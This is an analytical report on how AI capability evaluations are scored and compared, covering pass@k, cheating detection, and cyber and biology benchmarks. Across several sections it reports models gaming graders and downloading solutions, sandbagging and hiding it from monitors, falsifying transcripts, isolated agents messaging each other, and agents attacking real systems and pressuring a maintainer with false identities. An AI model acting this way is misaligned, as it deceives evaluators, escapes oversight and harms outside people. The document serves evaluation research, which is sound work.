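One advantage of physical attempts is that the experiment itself can show which protocol works. A novice who tests ten different protocols, each with a 10% chance of working, has a 65% chance of finding at least one that works. This is pass@10, and it is the right measure here if the novice can recognise success. In the trial, participants could send DNA samples for sequencing every day and got the results within 24 hours. An attacker without such a service might not learn that an early step had failed until the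 whole procedure was over.

Running several copies of an experiment at once saves time but does little to raise the chance of success if the copies share a mistake. Suppose a protocol has a 20% chance of being sound, and a dish prepared with a sound protocol works half the time. Ten dishes have a 20% chance of producing at least one success if they all follow the same protocol, because an unsound protocol ruins them all, and a 65% chance if each follows a different protocol.

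Early checks matter even more in a long procedure. Suppose a project has three steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and the novice has enough materials to try each step three times. If every failure is visible immediately, the novice can repeat just the failed step, and the chance of completing the project is 67%. If failures become visible only at the end, the novice has to start over each time, and the chance is 33%. A model that can explain how to check each step could therefore help more than one that writes slightly better protocols, but a test that grades only the protocol would not measure this benefit.

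OpenAI made a related argument about its protein test, which it is now retiring. The model had to find which of five proteins binds to a target, without being told that only one does. OpenAI set the threshold at 30%, arguing that experiments are costly and errors compound, so a step that rarely succeeds can hold back a whole project. But the GPT-5.6 card reports pass@4. If all the tasks were equally hard, a model that succeeded in only 8.5% of single attempts would reach 30% at pass@4, so it could meet the threshold and still be unreliable in the way OpenAI described.

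The lenient measure did no harm in this case because GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.6% even with four attempts, but it could have caused a false alarm. OpenAI found that some unreleased versions of Astra had worked out from a variable name containing "single_true" that each group had one right answer. An agent that knew this and guessed at random would score 59% at pass@4, almost twice the threshold.

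## Checking the runs before counting them

In OpenAI's protein test, a variable name gave away part of the answer, so a model could have passed without knowing the biology. That would have been a false success, an attempt scored as a success even though the model did not use the ability under test. There are also false failures, in which something other than a lack of ability stopped the model. Evaluators need to find both before they calculate pass@k.

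### How retries magnify an error

Suppose a model cannot solve a task as intended, but 1% of its attempts succeed through an unintended shortcut. Its pass@1 is 1%, which few readers would notice, but its pass@12 is 1 − 0.99^12, or 11.4%, and its pass@30 is 26.0%. Running more attempts would make these estimates more precise without correcting the error.

In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI described a search through the organisation's past transcripts, the full records of what agents wrote and did. Agents had succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of the logs for Cybench and 4.8% of those for an internal version of CVE-Bench. On a task that a model cannot solve honestly, such rates would grow as follows:

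| Attempts that succeed by a shortcut | pass@12 | pass@30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3.5% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 11.4% | 26.0% |
| 4.8% | 44.6% | 77.1% |

The effect on a whole benchmark depends on how the shortcuts are spread across tasks. If a model always finds a shortcut in one task out of 100 and never in the others, 1% of all attempts are false successes, but they add at most one point to the benchmark's pass@12. If the model finds a shortcut in 1% of its attempts at every task and can't solve any task without one, the false successes add 11.4 points.

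Retries partly make up for random false failures. Suppose a model's true success rate is 20%, and a fault in the harness ruins half of its attempts at random. Pass@1 falls from 20% to 10%, but pass@30 falls only from 99.9% to 95.8%. But if a missing file ruins every attempt, the score is zero for any k.

### False successes

Hamin and Edelman distinguish solution contamination, in which the agent gets information that gives away the answer, from grader gaming, in which it exploits a gap in the scoring. Evaluators can look for four types of false success:

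| Cause | Signs in the record | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut in the environment | The agent reads the flag from the test's own files or attacks the machine running the test | Close the route and repeat the attempts |
| Leaked answer | The agent searches for the competition's name or opens a published solution | Block the source or use unpublished tasks |
| Memorised solution | The right answer appears after little or no relevant work; scores are much higher on old tasks than on new ones | Change the flag and the details of the task, or write new tasks |
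| Faulty checker | The program records a success, but the transcript contains no working attack | Fix the checker and rescore every attempt |

In the CVE-Bench cases, agents gamed the grader by crashing the target server with a generic attack instead of exploiting the intended flaw. Crashing a server can do real damage, so these runs are evidence of some ability, but not of the ability to exploit that flaw.

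Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, measured how much false successes can inflate a score. They work at Dreadnode, a security company. They gave 22 models one attempt at each of 23 Cybench tasks under three different prompts, with web search available, and checked all the transcripts in four steps:

1. A judge model read each transcript and looked for cheating.
2. A program searched for suspicious text, such as a web search that named the competition.
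3. The judge looked again at actions that only the program had flagged.
4. A person settled the remaining disagreements and checked a selection of the other verdicts.

The researchers added the program because the judge tended to miss signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages.

When the prompt had no rule against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of tasks but solved only 26.1% cleanly. GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks, only two of them cleanly. A model that downloads a solution hasn't shown that it could have worked it out itself, though "cheating" is a debatable word for a web search that nobody had forbidden.

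Kouremetis and colleagues found that cheating accounted for 37.1% of passes and 15.4% of all logs, including failures. The 15.4% is the figure to compare with CAISI's 0.3% for the same benchmark, which is also a share of all logs. However, Kouremetis and colleagues used a broader definition of cheating and had no rule to discourage it.

A second prompt told the models to solve the task legitimately and not to search for the solution. For the 21 models with valid runs under both prompts, total passes went from 205 to 204, while clean passes rose from 130 to 174. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 8 clean passes out of 19 to 20 out of 20. The models could apparently have solved many of the tasks legitimately but took the easier route when the prompt didn't forbid it.

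Subtracting the cheated passes can therefore make a model look weaker than it is. In a test meant to rule a capability out, that could be a worse error than counting them. Closing the loophole and repeating the attempts is safer. Adding a rule to the prompt takes little effort but isn't enough alone, since eight models still had cheated passes under a third, much stricter prompt.

### False failures

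| Cause | Signs in the record | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines, or does only a harmless part of the task | Use a version trained not to refuse, as in the gpt-oss biology tests |
| Safety filter | A reply is missing or breaks off, or the developer's service returns an error | Ask the developer to switch the filter off and repeat the attempt |
| Broken environment | Every model fails at the same point, often with the same error | Confirm that the intended solution works, then repair and repeat |
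| Timeout | The attempt ends while the agent is still making progress | Extend the limit and report timeouts separately |
| Deliberate underperformance | The model fails easy tasks but solves harder ones, or its reasoning mentions holding back | Try other elicitation methods or assume a conservative upper bound |

Kouremetis and colleagues excluded Grok 4.20's whole run under their second prompt because the model stopped within six messages on 18 of the 23 tasks and never used a tool on 13. Counting the run would have made the model look incapable of tasks it had barely attempted. The researchers also labelled timeouts separately from other failures.

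Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is the hardest cause to identify, because a deliberate mistake can look exactly like an accidental one. In an exercise it calls an auditing game, AISI has evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging.

Evaluators also have to decide which transcripts to read. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint exercise by government institutes. In the cybersecurity part, the institutes mostly checked only the baseline runs for common failure modes. This saves time but can miss faults that appear only when evaluators change the settings.

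Checking only successes or only failures biases the score. Suppose an agent succeeds in 10 of 50 attempts, but three of the successes are false and four of the failures turn into successes once the evaluators fix the harness. Evaluators who check only the successes report 14%, those who check only the failures report 28%, and those who check both report the correct figure, 22%. If the threshold were 20%, checking only the successes would wrongly place the model below it.

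### AISI's study of cheating in cyber tests

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports how often models try to cheat in AISI's own cyber tests. It counts an action as cheating if the rules prohibit it or if it goes outside the task's scope to reach the goal by an unintended route. The label doesn't necessarily imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for the five models:

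| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

A language model monitor read the reasoning and actions in each run and labelled the run and the individual actions. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms. It also tested the monitor on cheating that people had already identified, to estimate how much it missed. Because the monitor may still miss some cases, AISI calls the rates lower bounds.

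That is reasonable if false alarms are very rare. But suppose a monitor catches 80% of the runs with cheating, wrongly flags 3% of the clean ones, and flags 10% of all runs. The true rate of cheating is then only about 9%. Because most runs are clean, false alarms can outnumber missed cases even when the false-alarm rate is low.

The rates count attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked, so they don't measure how much cheating inflated AISI's scores. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes. It knows of no successful cheat in those results, but it cannot rule out one that went unnoticed.

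Asking the models was not a reliable alternative, because they did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 also produced no reasoning for the prohibited action in 87% of its cheating cases, and Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the action in 40% of its cases. Evaluators therefore have to examine what the agent did as well as what it wrote.

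In one case, AISI had misconfigured a task, making it unsolvable. The model kept looking for other ways to get the flag, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The fault would normally have caused a false failure, but here it could have led to a false success. A setup error can also make a task easier, as the misconfigured router in Zero Energy did. Evaluators can catch many such errors by running the intended solution in the finished environment before any model tries the task.

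### One model, three time horizons

After finding cheating, evaluators still have to decide how to score it. METR (2026) faced this problem when it measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks. Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
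|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, although they all come from the same attempts. For example, suppose a model makes 20 attempts at the longest tasks, with 6 honest successes, 8 ordinary failures and 6 cheating attempts. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if the evaluators discard the cheating attempts and 60% if cheating counts as success. The 60% rate is still above the 50% mark that defines the time horizon, so the evaluators have to extrapolate to even longer tasks, for which they have no data.

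Each rule has its own bias. Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly, as Opus 4.8 apparently could in the Cybench experiment. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts can skew the sample toward easy tasks, because models may cheat more on tasks they find hard. For Sol, discarding them also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most.

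METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but it is less independent than one based on METR's own tests.

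Evaluators who find cheating can publish the score under each of the three rules. If all three scores fall on the same side of the threshold, the choice of rule doesn't affect the decision. Otherwise, the evaluators need to rerun the affected tasks with the loopholes closed.

### Attempts that communicate

Even legitimate successes can mislead if the attempts were not independent, because the pass@k formula assumes they were. That assumption failed badly in the July 2026 evaluation in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Together, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

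A smaller example shows how communication between agents changes the statistics. Suppose each of 12 agents has a 5% chance of solving a task alone. If they work separately, there is a 46% chance that at least one succeeds, and the average success rate is 5%. If any agent that finds the solution immediately sends it to the others, the chance of at least one success is still 46%, but all 12 agents then succeed, so the average success rate rises to 46%.

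The true success rate for a single attempt by an agent working alone is 5%, but an evaluator who sees 12 successes in 12 attempts and assumes the attempts are independent would calculate a 95% lower bound of 78% on that rate. The evaluator should instead count all 12 as one result, from a single attempt by a team.

Real collaboration can also change pass@12, because agents can divide the work or build on each other's partial results. A test of collaborating agents can't measure what one agent would do alone, but an attacker could also run a team, so this can be useful if the evaluators intend the collaboration and repeat the test with several separate teams.

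An agent can affect later attempts even after its own run has ended. In AISI's July incident, one agent left instructions and accounts on a public website, and later agents found and used them. Those later attempts did not start fresh, and their results depended partly on the order of the runs. Evaluators should reset everything that attempts share, and check whether any agent used material that it was not given and did not create.

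The transcripts may also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them. Evaluators therefore need a second record that the agent cannot change, such as network logs.

### Realistic tools and real targets

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models on two cyber ranges. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters to prevent false failures. As a result, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

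Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt had led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. But agents also acted this way when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that in a later experiment Anthropic restarted the model from a particular point in the transcript, and it began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The 83% is the chance of an attack once a run has reached that point, so it isn't comparable with the 21% rate for runs from a fresh start.

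Incidents can also be so rare that evaluators who read only a sample of transcripts would probably miss them. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reports that it reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which its models had broken into real systems. The prompt had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Someone who read a random 1% of the transcripts would have had about a 6% chance of seeing at least one of the six.

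These runs were also poor measurements. In four of the six, the model had trouble reaching its simulated target and attacked a real company with the same name instead. Breaking into that company showed some of the model's abilities, but not whether it could have solved the task.

Isolating the agents is safer but less realistic. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) describes a proposal to run the tests online, which would break with a generation-long practice of isolating such software. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks.

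After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. It had restricted internet access, which evaluators must now justify instead of granting by default. It had also introduced live monitoring and changed the design of the tests and their environments.

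### Comparing scores from before and after

Such changes can alter a score even if the model stays the same. Removing internet access may reduce false successes from published solutions but increase false failures from missing tools. A live monitor may wrongly stop some attempts; if it stops 10% at random, a 30% success rate falls to 27%. New instructions about what is in scope may also change the agent's approach, as they did in the Cybench experiment.

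Suppose last year's model succeeded in 40 of 100 attempts with internet access, and this year's succeeds in 36 of 100 without it. The scores look like a small decline. The old transcripts show that the agent didn't use the internet in 25 of its successes, downloaded a tool or a manual in 9, and found a published solution in 6. Without the internet, the old model might have succeeded only 25 times, or up to 40 times if it could have found another way in the other 15 attempts. The new model could therefore be anywhere from 4 points worse to 11 points better.

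As with a change of scaffold, evaluators can settle this by running the old model in the new environment. Running the new model in the old environment would bring back the danger that led to the changes. If the old model succeeds in 28 of 100 attempts under the new conditions, the new model's 36 is an improvement of 8 points, with a sampling error of about 7 points at 100 attempts each. Evaluators could reduce that error by running more attempts, as long as the old model is still available.

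Even if evaluators copy common tools and manuals into the isolated environment, the new score may be too low to guide a decision about safeguards, because real attackers have the whole internet. Evaluators who want to rule out a capability should look for failed attempts in which the agent asked for something it could have downloaded with internet access, supply it, and run those tasks again.

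## Reading and comparing published results

Evaluators who have checked every run can still summarise the results in very different ways. Suppose a model tries 20 tasks many times. It succeeds in 90% of its attempts at four of them and 15% of its attempts at another six, and it never solves the other ten. Its developer could publish any of these figures:

| Measure | Score | Position relative to a 40% alert line |
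|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 22.5% | Below |
| pass@12 | 45.7% | Above |
| Success on all 12 attempts | 5.6% | Below |

If the developer's policy calls for a closer look at 40%, the pass@12 score triggers it but the pass@1 score does not. Pass@k first exceeds 40% at the seventh attempt, rising from 38.7% to 40.4%. Most of the gap between pass@1 and pass@12 comes from the six tasks with a 15% success rate, which add 4.5 points to pass@1 and 25.7 points to pass@12.

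The choice of tasks can matter just as much. If the evaluators remove the ten unsolved tasks as faulty, pass@1 rises to 45%, which is above the threshold. Removing them would be correct if nobody could solve them, as with the ten impossible InterCode tasks, but would inflate the score if they were only hard.

### What recent reports disclose

To compare two published scores, a reader needs to know how each evaluator chose the tasks, attempts, limits, tools and safeguards. The table below gives these details for nine results published between July and September 2026. Six come from OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra and from *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement that accompanied the second card. The other three come from Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 by AISI and CAISI (2026).

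SRE-Bench tests agents on reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. In ExploitBench and ExploitGym, agents turn known flaws into working attacks. In FrontierCyber, they pursue security goals on current commercial products. "Not stated" means that the test's written description omits the detail.

| Test and tester | Tasks | Attempts and measure | Limit per attempt | Scaffold and tools | Safeguards |
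|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench, OpenAI | 262 | pass@1 and pass@4 | Not stated | Scaffold not stated | Not stated |
| SRE-Bench, Vals AI | 262 | Share fully solved, apparently in one attempt | Not stated | Same command-line loop and toolkit for every model | Not stated |
| ExploitBench, OpenAI | 41 | Milestones pooled over five attempts | Not stated | Debugging tools for V8; scaffold not stated | Off |
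| ExploitBench with recent flaws, OpenAI | 20 | Attempts not stated | 300 turns | Not stated | Not stated |
| ExploitGym, OpenAI | 869 | Attempts not stated | Token cap of unstated size, no time limit | Offline; scaffold not stated | Off |
| CVE-Bench, OpenAI | 34 of 40 | pass@1 from three attempts | Not stated | Remote access only, no source code | Not stated |
| Internal CTFs, OpenAI | 63 | Not stated | Not stated | Linux machine with common attack tools | Not stated |
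| FrontierCyber, Irregular | 226 | Challenges solved; attempts not stated | Not stated | No public internet; scaffold not stated | Not stated |
| The Last Ones, CAISI and AISI | One range | Ten attempts; average step reached and completions | 100 million tokens | Not stated | Off for closed American models |

Only two of the nine descriptions give the limit as a number. McFadyen and colleagues found the same omission in most of the sources they reviewed. Without that number, readers may be unable to tell whether a higher score elsewhere reflects a better model or a longer attempt, even when the reported score is correct.

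The CVE-Bench row shows the problem with partial task sets. OpenAI left out six of the 40 tasks because it had trouble moving them to its own systems. A model that solved 31 of the other 34 would score 91%, but its score on the full benchmark could be from 78% to 93%.

Published Cybench results also cover different subsets of tasks. The full benchmark has 40 tasks, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran 33 of them, and Kouremetis and colleagues ran 23. The best scaffolds in the 33-task experiment solved 15 tasks, or 45%. On all 40 tasks, the result would have been between 37.5% and 55%, depending on how many of the other seven they solved. A fair comparison covers only the tasks that both teams ran, so readers need a list of each team's tasks.

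### SRE-Bench on the first attempt and within four

*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) introduced SRE-Bench, which uses private programs because a model may recognise a public one from its training data instead of analysing it. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing the 19 programs, which average about 17,000 lines of code. The programs were compiled in different ways, some with protections against analysis, to produce 262 versions, called instances. Each instance has six tasks, and an agent fully solves it only by completing all six.

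OpenAI reports the share of instances that its two models fully solved:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% |

Astra leads by 32.1 points on the first measure and 30.5 on the second. Carelessly comparing Astra's pass@1 with Sol's pass@4 would shrink the lead to 19 points, while comparing Astra's pass@4 with Sol's pass@1 would inflate it to 43.

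The gap looks different if one counts failures. On single attempts, Sol fails 3.7 times as often as Astra. After four attempts, Astra leaves two instances unsolved and Sol leaves 82, which is 41 times as many. The second comparison is more informative for a defender who relies on these protections to keep a program's workings secret, because someone with a copy of the program can usually retry as often as they like.

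OpenAI's pass@4 figure almost certainly counts an instance as solved if any of four attempts solved it. OpenAI describes the figure as the maximum accuracy achieved by any of four trials, which could also mean the score of the best of four complete runs through the benchmark. But chance typically moves Astra's score on a complete run by no more than about 2 points, so the best of four runs is very unlikely to be 11 points above the average. The pass@1 scores are probably averages over several runs, because they don't correspond to a whole number of instances out of 262.

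If every instance had been equally hard, Sol's pass@1 of 55.9% would have given a pass@4 of 96.2%. Its actual pass@4 was 68.7%, because many instances were too hard for it. If both scores come from the same four attempts, Sol succeeded 81% of the time on instances it solved at least once, and Astra 89%. Most of Astra's advantage therefore comes from solving instances that Sol never solved, rather than from greater reliability on the ones both could solve.

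These results are precise for the 262 instances but are weaker evidence about reverse engineering in general, because all the instances come from 19 programs. SRE-Bench still covers more programs than two earlier benchmarks that also used newly written software, which had 13 and 12 programs according to Spence and colleagues.

Spence and colleagues had tested Sol a few weeks earlier, and it fully solved 31.5% of instances, far below OpenAI's 55.9%. They also report that Sol completed an average of 61.4% of the six tasks on each instance. A reader who noticed only the 61.4% could conclude that the two tests roughly agreed.

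Vals AI, which developed the benchmark with Spence and colleagues, ran every model in the same command-line loop. OpenAI reports the highest score at any level of reasoning effort and doesn't describe its scaffold or limits. Any of these differences could help explain the 24-point gap, which is about three-quarters of the gap between Sol and Astra in OpenAI's own test.

None of the five models that Vals AI tested fully solved any of the 64 instances based on games. But Astra failed on only two instances in the whole benchmark at pass@4, so it must have solved at least 62 of those 64.

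OpenAI also lists a score of 12.5% for Claude Opus 5, next to Sol's 55.9%. Vals AI's results for each type of program imply a score of about 12.2% for Opus 5, so OpenAI's figure probably comes from the benchmark developers' test. If so, OpenAI is comparing a rival's score in the developers' harness with its own model's score in a more favourable one. Sol led Opus 5 by about 19 points in the developers' harness, compared with about 43 in OpenAI's table.

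### Changes in limits, scoring and task sets

OpenAI built its newer version of ExploitBench from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0%, about seven times Sol's 5.5%. OpenAI explains in a footnote that Sol's score is an artefact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit. Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits, and Astra's score is about 3.4 times that.

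OpenAI also warns that some of the flaws may not permit the required attack. If only 12 of the 20 do, the highest possible score is 60%, and Astra's 39.0% is 65% of that. A score of 39.0% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that most of the achievable work was still beyond the model.

The original ExploitBench gives partial credit through 16 milestones for each flaw, the last of which is arbitrary code execution (running code of the attacker's choosing on the target). OpenAI counts a milestone if any of five attempts reaches it. If one attempt reaches milestones 1 to 6 and another reaches 1 to 4, 7 and 8, the score for that flaw is 8 out of 16, even though no attempt reached more than six. The result is neither pass@1 nor pass@5, and a score of 50% doesn't mean the model can exploit half of the flaws.

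OpenAI changed this scoring rule between its July and September cards, and any attempt that achieves arbitrary code execution now earns full credit for the flaw. It also updated the systems that run the test, and it reports that the changes raised scores slightly overall. On SEC-Bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in browser engines, OpenAI replaced the public grader because the grader could not reliably identify the cause of a crash. Scores from the two cards are therefore not directly comparable on either test. The new Sol scores in the September announcement are the ones to compare with Astra's.

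Taking the best result across reasoning levels biases a score upward, just as taking the best of several scaffolds does. With five equally good levels and a standard error of 2 points for each, the bias averages about 2.3 points. This matters little when two models are 30 points apart, but it could decide a close ranking if one developer reports the maximum and another reports a single setting.

A published score can come from a different version of the model than the one named. On ExploitGym, OpenAI lists 30.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 30.3% for Sol. According to a footnote, the Fable score comes from Mythos, which is Fable with fewer safeguards. The comparison is useful for judging what the underlying models can do, but not what a customer could get from Fable. OpenAI also removed the usual six-hour limit for its own models and doesn't state whether the Anthropic model had one.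 It reports, however, that the limit made little difference to its own models' scores.

Outside testers change their benchmarks too. In July, OpenAI reported that Sol had solved 19 of Irregular's 197 FrontierCyber challenges. By September, Sol's result was 34 of 226:

| Predicted difficulty | Sol, July card | Sol, September | Astra, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 11% | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 12% | 15% | 30% |
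| Hard | 5% | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All challenges | 9.6% | 15.0% | 38.1% |

Irregular compares the two models on the same version of the benchmark, where Astra solved about 2.5 times as many challenges as Sol. Someone who used Sol's score from the July card instead would conclude that Astra's success rate was about four times Sol's.

The difficulty labels are predictions, and they don't match the September results well. Both models solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones, and Sol solved a smaller share of the Easy challenges than of the Medium or Hard ones. Readers therefore learn little from the claim that a model is "able to solve Hard challenges" without a description of those challenges.

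The published AISI results for GPT-5.5 also differ. Digital Today reported an average success rate of 71.4% on the institute's most difficult CTF tasks, while OpenAI's July card gives a score of 85.0%, with a margin of 11.6 points, on what it calls AISI's expert-level tasks. AISI sorts its narrow cyber tasks into four difficulty levels, so both figures may refer to the top level. The institute may have changed the tasks or the token limit between the tests. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether the difference of about 14 points reflects better elicitation, different tasks or chance.

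Sol scored 95.0% on the same expert-level tasks, with a margin of error of 9.8 points. The upper end of that range is 104.8%, which is impossible, so the margin is probably an ordinary symmetric error bar, which works poorly for scores close to 0% or 100%.

### Saturated tests and their replacements

During 2025, OpenAI's reported CTF scores rose from 27% to 76%. By July 2026, models solved most of the original challenges so reliably that OpenAI had replaced them with 63 harder ones, and Sol scored 96.7% on the new set. Plotting 27%, 76% and 96.7% on one line would understate the progress, because the last score is for harder tasks.

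OpenAI chose the 63 tasks because GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved them, which puts that model at a disadvantage in later comparisons. If a model solves every task 30% of the time and evaluators run it four times on each, it will fail all four attempts on about 24% of the tasks. If the evaluators keep only those tasks, the model's recorded score on them will be zero, but it would score about 30% on a rerun. Evaluators should therefore rerun the older model on the selected tasks before comparing it with a newer one.

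The number of attempts matters less as scores approach 100%. A model with a pass@1 of 96.7% can gain at most 3.3 points from retries. But models with scores this high can still differ in consistency. If Sol's success rate were 96.7% on every task, it would succeed on all of 12 attempts only about 67% of the time. The test would therefore still distinguish Sol from a more reliable model for an attacker who needs every attempt to succeed.

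In September, OpenAI retired both its internal CTFs and CVE-Bench because models had saturated them. It replaced them with six automated tests:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| SRE-Bench, pass@1 | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| Sandbox Bench | 4.5% | 45.5% |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| ExploitBench with recent flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% |

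Some of the replacement benchmarks stayed difficult for only a few weeks. Spence and colleagues published SRE-Bench on 11 August and described reverse engineering as largely unsolved. On 3 September, OpenAI reported that Astra had solved 88.0% of the instances on its first attempt. Astra also got a perfect score on ExploitBench at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested, so that benchmark can no longer be used to measure whether more effort helps.

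OpenAI suspects that memory inflated the ExploitBench score. In one task, Astra received the description and fix for a flaw from 2023 but could not build a working attack. It then recalled a different flaw, from 2024, and used it to run its own code. A score of 100% therefore doesn't show that Astra can exploit any V8 flaw described to it.

The newer version reduces the effect of memory by using recent flaws, but the drop from 100% to 39.0% doesn't measure that effect. The older test combines the best results of five attempts, and the newer one has different flaws and includes attacks on official releases of Chrome. Measuring the effect of memory would require old and new flaws of similar difficulty, the same number of attempts and the same scoring.

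Sandbox Bench goes further in avoiding memorised answers, because all but one of the flaws in its challenges were previously unknown. Its 22 challenges are based on software similar to what OpenAI uses to contain programs and filter their network traffic. Astra succeeded on ten challenges and Sol on one. With only 22 challenges, each is worth 4.5 percentage points, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap this large.

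### From test results to a classification

Pass rates played a limited role in OpenAI's decisions about the Critical level in cybersecurity. In July, OpenAI ruled out that level for Sol based mainly on VulnLMP, an open-ended test on widely used, hardened software. Sol worked for several days at a time, pursuing many lines of investigation in parallel while separate programs checked its claims. It found real flaws and sometimes gained partial control over the target, but did not produce a complete working attack. According to OpenAI, the main obstacle was deciding which flaws deserved further work.

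For Astra, OpenAI dropped VulnLMP and used the new benchmarks and tests supervised by its own experts. The experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and common research tools. Astra ran in Codex at the Ultra setting, with web access and up to 64 sub-agents. The experts monitored its safety and checked its results but were not allowed to give it ideas or steer its research.

In the browser test, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. According to OpenAI, the attack let Astra run commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page file. In the operating-system test, Astra needed less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's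 access into full control.

These two results match much of the wording of the Critical threshold, because Astra attacked hardened, widely used systems through unknown flaws with little human help. Both results show that Astra can do this at all, so the lack of a pass rate matters less than it would for a claim about reliability.

But the threshold also refers to "many" systems and flaws of every severity, and OpenAI describes only two successful targets in detail. It doesn't publish how many others it tried or how many attempts each one took. Two successes on two targets would be much stronger evidence for "many" than two successes on 20. The benchmarks provide some further evidence, since Astra also used unknown flaws in several of them, but whether all this amounts to "many" is a matter of judgement.

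The comparison with Sol is also imperfect, because the tests OpenAI used to rule out Critical for Sol were different from those it used to conclude that Astra had reached it. Sol might have done better in Codex with 64 sub-agents. The setup probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since Astra scored higher than Sol on all six automated tests, in some cases by a very wide margin. But only rerunning Sol in that setup would show how much of the difference came from the model.

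Irregular's tests support the claim of a large increase in ability, but they did not reproduce the result that mattered most for the classification. Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in databases, browsers and phones, but Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In its browser test, Irregular switched off the content sandbox, which contains an attack after the first break-in.

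OpenAI and Irregular can both be right, because they used different targets and settings. Irregular's agents had no access to the public internet, while OpenAI's had web access and up to 64 sub-agents. Irregular also had only seven Elite challenges. Astra solved none of them, but if they were a random sample, that result is still compatible with Astra being able to solve up to 35% of such challenges. An outside tester could settle more of the disagreement by repeating OpenAI's browser test with the same resources.

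The pass rates justified a closer look, and OpenAI's experts produced the decisive evidence. Irregular confirmed a sharp improvement but did not confirm attacks on fully hardened systems. OpenAI did not give a pass rate at which a model becomes Critical, which avoids tying a major decision to an arbitrary percentage but makes the decision harder for outsiders to check.

Judgement can matter even more in biology. In Anthropic's trial with Claude Mythos 5.2, every result was a human estimate. Changing the number of attempts could not have moved a score across a threshold, but stricter graders could have led to a different conclusion.

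Concluding that a model is below a threshold requires assuming that it tried its best. OpenAI concluded that Astra was below the Critical level in biology after it missed the threshold on four tests. In a separate experiment, OpenAI told models to underperform on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and to hide it. A monitor that read the models' reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI acknowledges that it probably could not reliably catch such behaviour. The experiment is evidence that Astra can hide underperformance when told to, not that it did so in the biology tests.

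### Kimi K3 in a common test

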